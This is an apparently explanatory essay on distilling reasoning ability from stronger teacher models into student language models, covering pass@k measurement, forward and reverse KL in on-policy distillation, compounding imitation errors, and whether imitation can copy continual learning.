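Busbridge and colleagues could measure what a teacher contributed because they had also trained the same networks without one. The equivalent test for a student that learns to reason is to train the same network, from the same starting weights and with a comparable amount of computation, as well as possible without the stronger teacher. The difference between the two results is the teacher's contribution. It can be large even if the student falls far short of the teacher, and close to zero when both results are good, as in chess, where some self-play networks were as strong without search as Stockfish's student.

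Students with the same network can still need different amounts of computation. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher answer each question twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without, and trained separate students on the two sets of answers. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer, so learning from them took far more computation. Students of the traces usually did better than students of the short answers at equal size, but usually did worse at equal computation. For example, a 3-billion-parameter student of the traces scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics problems, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student of the short answers. But on general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student of the short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student of the traces with a fifth of the training computation.

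### Two copies of one model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a comparison that comes close to the ideal test. DeepSeek's researchers took two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and gave it no reinforcement learning. The other had no teacher and learned by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The scores are percentages for a single attempt:

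| Test | Student of R1 | Reinforcement learning alone | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| Easier competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The copy trained without a teacher probably used more computation. It trained for more than 10,000 steps and wrote 512 answers at each, over 5 million in all. R1's student went through its samples two or three times, for a total of at most 2.4 million. These figures leave out R1's own training, which took 147,000 processor hours on top of training its base model. Leaving that out is reasonable if the teacher already exists, but otherwise someone has to train it first. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models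 and more reinforcement learning.

A teacher's measured contribution can also shrink when somebody finds a better way to train without one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer reinforcement learning recipe, applied to the same base model, averages 93.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 91.4% for R1's student. Both models score above 90% on all three tests, which leaves little room for a difference, so R1's student may still be ahead on harder problems.

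A model trained "without a teacher" may also have learned from another model's reasoning traces earlier, since the web now contains many of them. To rule this out, DeepSeek's researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some of this ability without such traces to copy.

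Reinforcement learning had a different kind of help, because the researchers knew the correct answers to the practice problems. Nobody has the answers to problems beyond human ability, so reinforcement learning would be a much weaker alternative to a superhuman teacher there, except where a program can check the result, as Lean does for proofs.

### Counting successes over many attempts

A higher score doesn't settle whether a student can solve problems that were out of its reach before. It may have found the right solution once in twenty attempts and now find it every second time. To tell these cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

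pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%. With one attempt, that is a gain of 45 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the model already had a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once before training, so it could gain almost nothing. Training made the model better at using an ability it already had. Now suppose another model goes from 0% to 5%. It gains only 5 points with one attempt but more than 99 points with 100 attempts, which looks like a new ability.

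In practice, researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 3 correct answers out of 10, for example, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

### What repeated attempts can't settle

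Guessing distorts the measure. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Researchers can limit this by reading the solutions, or by using programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

Any cutoff on the number of attempts is also arbitrary. A model that chose every token at random would eventually write a correct proof, so no success rate is exactly zero. If a student goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in two, most people would call that a new ability, even though success was always possible.

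On long tasks, better use of old abilities can look like a new ability. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10 billion attempts, and 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. By the pass@k test this is a new ability, although the model could already perform every step.

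Failing in many separate attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability either. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, gave a model 15 hard programming tasks. When it wrote many independent programs for each task, at least one passed the real tests on 86.7% of the tasks. With the same weights, it solved all 15 when it could read the failed tests and revise its program.

A student that beats the world champion in one attempt is superhuman at chess, even if it would have found the same moves once in a thousand tries before distillation. But whether distillation adds new ability or makes better use of existing ability matters for predicting how much a stronger teacher would help. If distillation only makes rare successes common, the student's earlier training limits what a stronger teacher can add.

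### Whether distillation widens the range of solvable problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, after a 7-billion-parameter model practised on 2,000 competition problems, its success rate on 821 others rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 when it had many attempts. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

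Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set, and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. DeepSeek's training run, for example, sampled 16 answers per question. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, a group that size has only a 0.16% chance of containing it. Training therefore mostly strengthens solutions that are already fairly common, which can make rarer ones less likely. A teacher's trace, by contrast, puts the rare solution directly into the student's training data.

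Yue and colleagues found that distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. They concluded that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from its teacher. This result comes from a single student. Equal numbers of attempts also don't mean equal computation, since students trained on reasoning traces write much longer answers. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, they wrote 7 to 15 times as much as students trained on short answers.

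Work from 2026 disputes both findings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues had called for more training and better exploration, and noted that in games such as Go, reinforcement learning improves play with no obvious limit. Their result covers methods from early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

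*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether distillation gives a student new ability. It tested eight pairs of students and teachers using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. All eight students did better when given one attempt per problem. In mathematics, however, when students had 1,024 attempts, the success rate fell after distillation in 10 of the 16 combinations of teacher and test. One student gained 7.8 percentage points on AIME 2024 with one attempt but lost 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems, with 1,024. Programming and factual questions showed no such reversals. On one programming test, the gain grew from 2.3 points with one attempt to 18.8 with 512.

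A student can score higher with one attempt per problem but lower with many if it improves on problems it often solved and gets slightly worse on those it rarely solved. Suppose its success rate rises from 50% to 70% on one problem and falls from 0.5% to 0.1% on another. With one attempt at each, its average rises from about 25% to 35%. With 1,024 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve the first problem at either success rate, but its chance of solving the second falls from 99% to 64%, so its average falls from almost 100% to 82%.

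Ge and colleagues prove that a student can get worse at some numbers of attempts even if the teacher is better than the student at every problem. A student that matched such a teacher exactly would improve at every number of attempts, so the losses occur because training doesn't produce an exact match. All four of the mathematics teachers had gone through reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed their range. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the programming teachers had also gone through reinforcement learning, and its student kept its gains.

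*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) cites further evidence on both sides. The developers of Qwen3 reported that on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. But Ding and Zhang matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher, by training the student to avoid tokens it gave a low probability. If that result holds widely, some of the improvement that seems to come from a teacher comes only from removing the student's own slips.

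### Random facts and branching calculations

Pass@k can't show what a student learned from its teacher, because nobody knows everything that was in the student's original corpus. Tang and Yang invented both the facts and the skill, so neither could have been in that corpus.

Their facts are lookup tables. Each table assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits, so no entry helps to predict another. A table combines two four-digit numbers one position at a time. If table 3 turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025, then it assigns 9 to the pair (1, 5), 0 to (2, 6), 2 to (3, 7) and 5 to (4, 8). Before distillation, each student learned 20 of the 25 tables and never saw the other five.

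The skill is working out the order of a calculation. In a chain, every step applies a table to the previous result and a new number. In a branching tree, the model must calculate separate parts, remember their results, and combine them later. The students had practised chains but not trees. The test problems had seven steps.

Tang and Yang then trained three copies of each student to serve as teachers. One learned the five missing tables, one learned to solve trees using the familiar tables, and one learned both. As a control, they used an unchanged copy of the student as a fourth teacher, with the same training on the same problems for its students. The experiment used on-policy distillation and four models from three families, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

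Students of the tree-solving teacher solved 79.10% of trees with shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.72% for students of the control. Students of the teacher with the extra tables correctly answered only 13.12% of single questions about those tables, still well above the control's 0.03%, and 0.54% of chains made up entirely of new tables. Even with 32 tries, the students solved 88.11% of the unseen trees but only 15.74% of the single questions about new tables.

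The title's claim that distillation teaches no new knowledge is too strong, because the students learned a good deal about the new tables, though too little to use them reliably. Each question about a table requires four separate entries, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors in the four positions are independent, a score of 13% means that the typical student got about 60% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. In one wrong answer that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135.

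Solving the trees was partly a new ability and partly better use of what the students already had. The students couldn't solve them before, and a teacher without the skill didn't help, so by the counterfactual test the ability was new and came from the teacher. But the students already knew every fact they used. A superhuman teacher's proof might work the same way if it combined familiar lemmas in an order nobody had thought of.

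Tang and Yang also ran a test with real material. One teacher, trained on 809 facts from 2026, answered 84.55% of questions about them, but its student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. Another teacher, trained on competition mathematics, solved 43.78% of new problems, and its student improved from 17.41% to 23.88%. The pattern is the same, though the mathematics student closed only about a quarter of the gap to its teacher, solving 13 more of the 201 problems than before.

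### The two directions of the KL divergence

The poor transfer of facts turned out to depend on the loss. The KL divergence isn't symmetrical, so it matters which model's probabilities do the weighting. The version used so far, called forward KL, weights each token by the teacher's probability p(v), so the student pays heavily for neglecting anything the teacher likes. Swapping the two models gives

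reverse KL = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability q(v), so it mainly penalises the student for writing tokens that the teacher gives a low probability. If the teacher gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.75 and "tea" 0.25, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL is 0.86 bits, because the student has almost dropped "tea". The reverse KL is only 0.35 bits, because the student nearly always writes "chocolate", which is also the teacher's most likely word.

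On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which makes it hard for the student to learn a fact it doesn't know. Suppose the next digit should be 8. The teacher gives 8 a probability of 0.98 and gives 0 and 3 a probability of 0.01 each. The student gives 8 a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between 0 and 3. Training changes the student's raw score for each token, and the strength of the upward push on token v is

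forward: p(v) − q(v)

reverse: q(v) × [D − ln (q(v) / p(v))]

where D is the whole reverse KL in natural logarithms, here about 3.90. The second expression follows from a formula that Li, Guo and colleagues give in *Beyond Imitation*. For the digit 8, the forward push is 0.979 and the reverse push is 0.011, about 90 times weaker. The factor q(v) is responsible. The student almost never writes 8, so reverse KL gives it almost no credit for moving towards 8. A tree is different because each step uses a familiar table, and the student probably gives the right next step a reasonable chance already.

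When Tang and Yang switched from reverse to forward KL and left everything else unchanged, accuracy on single questions about the new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% in one model and from 32.95% to 94.10% in another. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made almost no difference to these scores. The first model did about equally well at tree-solving with reverse KL (76.8%) and forward KL (76.4%). A method that mixes the two directions token by token scored higher on both tasks, with 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on the trees.

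Learning facts didn't teach the student to solve trees. One student trained with forward KL recalled every table it needed for a tree but worked through the numbers from left to right, as if the tree were a chain. Training on facts and training on tree-solving also changed the network in almost unrelated ways. In the one model for which Tang and Yang report the changes by depth, training on facts mostly altered the last layers, while training on tree-solving mostly altered the early and middle ones.

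Ordinary training on a fixed corpus minimises cross-entropy, which is forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's outputs. A student trained on a superhuman system's finished text therefore avoids reverse KL's weakness with new facts. It can learn the system's discoveries and methods if they appear often enough in the corpus.

### A small prover with a large teacher

A more realistic case is QED-Nano, the 4-billion-parameter prover that Gai and colleagues put in a scaffold. Its developers tested it after each stage of training, on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, started from a Qwen3 model that already wrote reasoning traces. They first trained it on proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, and then used reinforcement learning. These are the scores in percent:

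| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a scaffold | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Teacher | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Imitation accounts for 19.1 of the 19.6 points that training added on the first test, 13.8 of 25.4 on the second, and only 1.7 of 11.7 on the third. The first two tests grade whole proofs, and the third checks only the final answer. Imitation probably helped less on the third test because the starting model could already work out many answers but wrote bad proofs. Qu and colleagues found that its proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which they blame on earlier training that rewarded only correct answers. If so, the student learned much more from its teacher about writing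 rigorous arguments than about solving harder problems.

The split doesn't cleanly measure what each method can do, because reinforcement learning came second and built on what imitation had taught. Qu and colleagues had promising results from reinforcement learning alone, but found that starting with the teacher's proofs worked better. In the reinforcement learning stage, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and another model used it to grade the student's proofs. The comparison therefore can't show what the student would have achieved without help from stronger models.

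Imitation also made the student's outputs too long. No training proof was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the student often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was wrong. It repeated itself or wandered until it reached the length limit. Qu and colleagues compare this to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, which learned the form of its answers without the content. Reinforcement learning made the outputs shorter again.

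With the scaffold, the student roughly matched its teacher's scores on all three tests but used about 22 times as many tokens. In this scaffold, too, the model merges its own attempts into new ones, so all the proofs come from the same weights. The student could evidently produce much better proofs than its single attempts suggest, but neither stage of training had taught it to do so in one attempt.

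Qu and colleagues also trained three versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model on the teacher's proofs. With the best settings they tried for each, the version that had only learned to predict text averaged 0.29 points out of 7 on ProofBench, the one that had also learned to follow instructions averaged 2.11, and the one that had learned to write reasoning traces averaged 2.85. The proofs were almost useless to the first version, and a few thousand proofs from a superhuman system would probably do no more for a model like it. Stockfish's student started from random weights, but it had 15 billion evaluations to learn from.

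## The student's own mistakes, and the teacher's learning

QED-Nano's attempts were longest when its proofs had gone wrong, perhaps because its training data rarely showed how to continue from mistakes like its own. A fixed record of a stronger system's work usually has few such examples. It also captures what the system could do at the time, but not its ability to keep improving.

### How errors compound

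When a student works alone, one mistake can put it in a situation its corpus doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Someone who learned to drive only by watching a perfect driver would never have seen anyone steer back from the edge of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a student makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the situations its teacher encounters, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

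student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε

The square appears because a longer task gives the student more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which mistakes really do grow this fast. The formula fits a student that reads a string of zeros and ones and writes, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The student works from the last result it wrote, so one slip makes every later result wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of wrong results is

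T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

If the student slips once in 1,000 steps, the numbers are:

| Steps | Wrong results when continuing the teacher's text | Wrong results when continuing its own | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong results the student produces by about 87. The growth slows after that, because the share of results that are wrong levels off at about half.

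The damage is smaller if the student can recover. Ross and colleagues prove that it is then at most uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over right after it. But ε now refers to mistakes in the situations the student gets into, so the student needs training in those situations.

### Why long tasks can be easier than the bound suggests

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how low that rate becomes when a student trains on complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a possible student would choose differently at least once in 5% of tasks, the chance that none of 100 demonstrations would reveal the difference is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, however many steps each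 demonstration has. Errors can compound more over longer demonstrations, but longer demonstrations also make a faulty student easier to detect.

For such a teacher, Foster and colleagues prove that the student's expected shortfall after n demonstrations is at most a constant times

R log|Π| / n

where R is the range of possible scores for a whole task and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the score adds up over the steps, R grows with the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. For language generation the results were similar but less clear.

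The theorem assumes that the student uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that some setting of those weights would reproduce the teacher exactly. The second assumption is a problem for many superhuman teachers. For example, a chess network without search probably can't reproduce Stockfish's choices, however many games it learns from, so some errors will remain and may compound. The student's shortfall can still grow with the square of the number of steps if the teacher chooses at random among several options and the score adds up over the steps.

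### How the teacher can correct the student's own work

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. It starts with a student trained on the teacher's demonstrations. The student then attempts the task, and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. These examples join the corpus, a new student trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. One of their tests was a kart-racing game, where the corpus would soon include examples of how to get back onto the track.

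On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models:

1. The training program gives the student a problem.
2. The student writes a complete answer, including any mistakes.
3. The teacher reads the answer. At every position, it gives its probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written up to that point.
4. The program calculates the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities at each position and adds up the results.
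5. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this total, and the changed student writes a new answer.

*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) gives the standard loss as

E[Σ KL(q(· | s) ‖ p(· | s))]

where q is the student, p is the teacher, and s is the problem plus the part of the answer already written. The sum runs over the positions in an answer, and E is the average over answers that the student writes. With a fixed corpus, the average would be over the teacher's answers. The formula uses reverse KL, but forward KL works with the student's text too.

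Suppose a student working on 47 × 86 writes "47 × 6 = 272" instead of 282. The teacher gave almost all of its probability to 8 as the second digit, so the loss on the 7 is high. The teacher also gives probabilities for what comes after the wrong line. If it would probably write "wait, 7 × 6 is 42, so carry 4", the student learns to check its work. But if the teacher would just add 272 to 3,760, the student learns to continue without checking.

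So the teacher has to be good at continuing flawed work. Lin and colleagues tested this in translation. On a standard measure of quality, their teacher scored 33.8 and a weaker model of the kind they used as a student scored 28.6. When the weaker model began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4, about halfway between the two. A superhuman teacher might have more trouble, since its own work would rarely contain a beginner's mistakes.

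### When live feedback helps

Live feedback is especially valuable when the teacher makes random mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher that usually makes a good choice but, with probability η at each step, makes a random one. The student's goal is to match the teacher as it would perform without this noise. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations the student needs grows with the length of the task, H, as

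1 / (1 − η)^(H+2)

With 1% noise, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. Most long demonstrations contain mistakes, and an early one can lead the rest of the demonstration away from the situations that matter. If the teacher instead comments on the student's own attempts, the number needed grows at most with the square of the length.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the running total written out. They corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with a probability of 20%, and after the first error they corrupted every later token. Students trained on the teacher's fixed records learned nothing, and neither did students trained by ordinary on-policy distillation. Students reached perfect accuracy with the researchers' variant, in which the student always writes its most likely token during training instead of sampling, so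 random choices don't take it off course. When the teacher's tokens weren't corrupted, students learned fastest from its records.

In a second experiment, on school mathematics, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature to 4, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The student still learned to solve some problems with one version of their method, but none when trained on the fixed records or with ordinary on-policy distillation. The noisy teacher couldn't finish a solution, but it could still assign a higher probability to a sensible next token after text that the student had written.

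With a more reliable teacher, live feedback may add little. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter students on the probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers. Some students learned from text the teacher had written, and others from text they had written themselves. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Students that had practised on their own text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, though the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

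Training on the student's text also has weaknesses. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the teacher's guidance became less useful as the student's text grew longer, and sometimes reinforced repetitive or meaningless continuations. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of four teachers was the least effective. The paper attributes this to how well a teacher's probabilities separate the student's correct answers from its wrong ones, which depends on more than the teacher's ability.

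Another difficulty is that the teacher can comment only on what the student writes. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) finds that on-policy training becomes inefficient when the student can hardly produce the required behaviour. A superhuman proof could be an extreme case, because the student might never write the step that makes the proof work. In the paper's solution, the teacher writes short corrections starting from points in the student's text, so the student sees the missing step in a situation it reached itself.

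### Whether corrections count as outputs

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies a reward for every token. But the reward measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is right, so the student still trains only on the teacher's outputs.

The method can't be used with only an archive of a superhuman system's work, though, because most of the outputs are responses to text that the student writes during training. It requires access to the system itself, and usually to its probabilities as well.

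A fixed corpus can teach a student to recover from some of its mistakes if the corpus's makers anticipate them. ChessBench probably teaches some recovery by accident. Its positions came from games between people, so Stockfish evaluated many positions it would never have reached in its own games. Developers could do the same for proofs deliberately, by having the teacher continue thousands of flawed attempts by weaker models. They could also keep the teacher's false starts in its reasoning traces, although a much stronger teacher would make different mistakes from its student's.

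### Why an imitator might not be able to copy learning

Even with perfect corrections, the student stops learning when its training ends, while the teacher may go on improving. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability by default, so what a user explains in one conversation isn't available in the next unless an outside memory stores it.

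Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. His example is an imitator that watches a game-playing network learn the Atari game Breakout from random weights over a million steps. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights and have it continue. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The game player improves because a learning algorithm changes its weights, with each change building on earlier ones.
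2. The imitator's weights no longer change, so anything new has to be in its context (the text or other records it can take in at once) or in the temporary values it computes from that context.
3. To keep improving as the game player would, the imitator would have to simulate the player's learning algorithm, including all the later changes to its weights.
4. Imitation training can select only from what the imitator's network can compute. In practice, this doesn't include running a different large learning algorithm for millions of steps.
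5. The imitator may therefore copy the player at any stage it has watched, but it won't go on to discover what the player would have discovered next.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would find the learning algorithm and run it. He objects to the fourth step as applied to real networks. He also accepts that a model can imitate a small amount of learning, such as what a person might pick up in a minute, or the result of a month's study if the corpus already covers the subject. His claim is about long periods of learning that build new concepts on other new concepts, and he doesn't conclude from it that language models can't become superintelligent.

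The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth step relies partly on the fact that a network's layers limit how much sequential computation it can do per token. A network with 100 layers can't carry out a million dependent updates while producing one token, however much history is in its context. But this per-token limit doesn't settle what the network could do while producing millions of tokens.

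### Learning by taking notes

The obvious reply is that a language model can write down what it learns. When working through an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, it could explain a new concept in its own words, test the explanation on examples, and use it to understand the next concept. Writing also lets it do more sequential work than its number of layers would otherwise allow. The stored values that the network computes from its notes could partly substitute for changes to its weights. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that are especially useful to itself.

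Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on a corpus without any linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it would fail on difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. For each token, the model has to make sense of the books again with the same weights and the same few layers. In his view, the model's own notes don't help, because they are just one more textbook to make sense of. A human student would understand the books better after a month because reading them would have changed their brain.

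This reply seems too strong as a general claim. With suitable weights, a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps could simulate another network learning. Byrnes grants this kind of possibility but considers it irrelevant, because such a simulation would be extremely slow and training would be unlikely to find it. So the disagreement is about how good a model's notes could realistically be. His experiment would be a fair test, but he said nobody had run it.

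### Algorithm Distillation

The best-known attempt to teach learning by imitation is Algorithm Distillation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained separate agents by reinforcement learning on many related tasks. They saved each agent's history from its first random attempts to its final skill, including what it observed, what it did and what reward it received. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, using the loss

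−Σ log P(next action | earlier history, current observation)

The idea is that an agent's later actions are better than its earlier ones, so a network that predicts both well has to predict the improvement too.

In one task, the agent has 20 steps to find a hidden goal in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares. In a harder version, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 different tasks. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for these rooms and 4,000 for a maze that the agent sees as images. They then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with only its own attempts and rewards in the context.

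The transformer trained on the agents' learning histories got better from one attempt to the next in every environment. It came close to the best possible score on the key-and-door task, although most of the combinations of key and door positions were new to it. A transformer trained only on the agents' expert play failed to improve in most of the tasks. Laskin and colleagues also started both transformers with the history of a half-trained agent. The one trained on expert play stayed roughly at that agent's level, while the one trained on learning histories kept improving until it played near-perfectly.

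The transformer also needed fewer attempts to improve than the algorithm it had copied, partly because it could learn from edited histories. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from an agent's history, the agent appeared to improve faster, and the transformer learned to improve faster than the agent actually had. The original algorithm still reached slightly higher scores in the end.

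These results show that a model can learn something from a record of learning that it doesn't learn from a record of finished skill. Byrnes doubts that they show a model learning how to learn in the sense that matters. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a video-game boss's weak point can then beat the boss in five minutes without having learned how to make such discoveries. In the dark room, a network only needs to search the squares and return to the one that gave a reward. Its weights can store that strategy, so its context only has to hold the location of the goal.

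One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments does suggest that the transformer learned something more general. The agent had 100 chances to choose among ten slot machines. During training, the odd-numbered machines were better 95% of the time, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. The transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it hadn't just memorised which machines usually paid. But trying ten machines and favouring the best is a very simple form of learning. In the rooms, the transformer's context had to hold two to four attempts at a task for it to learn near-optimally, whereas a superhuman system may learn over millions of attempts.

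Byrnes suggests a more demanding test, in which researchers would cut off the learning histories well before the agents reached their best performance, train the imitator on what was left, and let it continue. If the imitator went on to perform far better than anything in its corpus, as the original agents would have done, it would have learned how to improve, whereas if it levelled off near their performance at the cutoff, it would have learned only what they already knew.

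### Retraining on the student's own work

The third reply is to stop freezing the weights. A student could work for a week, with its notes in its context, and then train on the most useful parts of that work. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* studies a version of this, in which a student learns to act as if its past experience were in its context even when it isn't. It reports consistent improvements over strong alternatives in mathematics, programming and tasks that involve taking actions. If such updates worked repeatedly, each round could start with concepts the previous round had added to the weights.

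Byrnes agrees that this would count as continual learning. But the ability would then come from the program that collects the data and updates the weights, not from imitating a teacher that learns, so his original claim would stand. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, though he offers this only as a prediction. He isn't persuaded by systems that retrain on proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean, because Lean gives them a reliable outside check that human mathematicians did without for most of history.

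Developers can combine imitation with another learning method. A student with a proof checker could keep improving, whether or not we call the process imitation. Without a reliable check, retraining the student on its own outputs could reinforce its mistakes along with its discoveries.

A related reply is that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. Researchers could build a network that updates its own weights as it runs, then use imitation to choose the update rule that best matches a teacher's progress. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if the right rule is among the options. But testing each rule would require a full run of a large learning process, so searching through many rules would take an enormous amount of computation.

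### The complete history of a self-taught player

Suppose a chess program taught itself to play in 40 million games, gaining 4,000 Elo points, and a student trains on all the games in order, each labelled with its number. The student can imitate the teacher at its best by continuing a game labelled 40,000,000. It should then play roughly as well as if it had trained on a large corpus of the teacher's late games, with the usual losses from its size and lack of search. The early games add little, except perhaps examples of how to exploit weak play.

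Asking for game 50,000,000 is different, because the corpus contains no such game. The student might predict that the later player would blunder less often, and a model that removes random mistakes could play slightly better than its corpus. But the loss never rewarded it for finding the strategies the teacher would have discovered over the next ten million games.

The student could also try to continue the teacher's learning process from the games in its context. If a game takes 100 tokens and the context holds a million, 10,000 games fit. Over that many games, the teacher improved by one Elo point on average, which raises its expected score against an equal opponent by about 0.14 percentage points. A student that ignored this improvement would predict the next game almost as well as one that modeled it, so training would do very little to teach the student how the teacher improves.

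Keeping only one game in 4,000, much as Laskin and colleagues thinned their histories, would fit the teacher's whole career into the context and make its improvement easy to see. But between one game and the next, the student would have to make up for everything the teacher had learned from the 3,999 missing games. During the recorded career, it could do this by recalling the chess knowledge it had learned for each stage. After the last recorded game, it would have to work out new chess knowledge itself.

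A corpus with the histories of thousands of different games would be more promising, because the student couldn't memorise one path of improvement and apply it everywhere. It might learn general habits, such as trying neglected moves and dropping ones that keep losing. Algorithm Distillation suggests this can work for simple families of tasks. It hasn't shown that the habits would take a student from beginner to superhuman level in an unfamiliar game.

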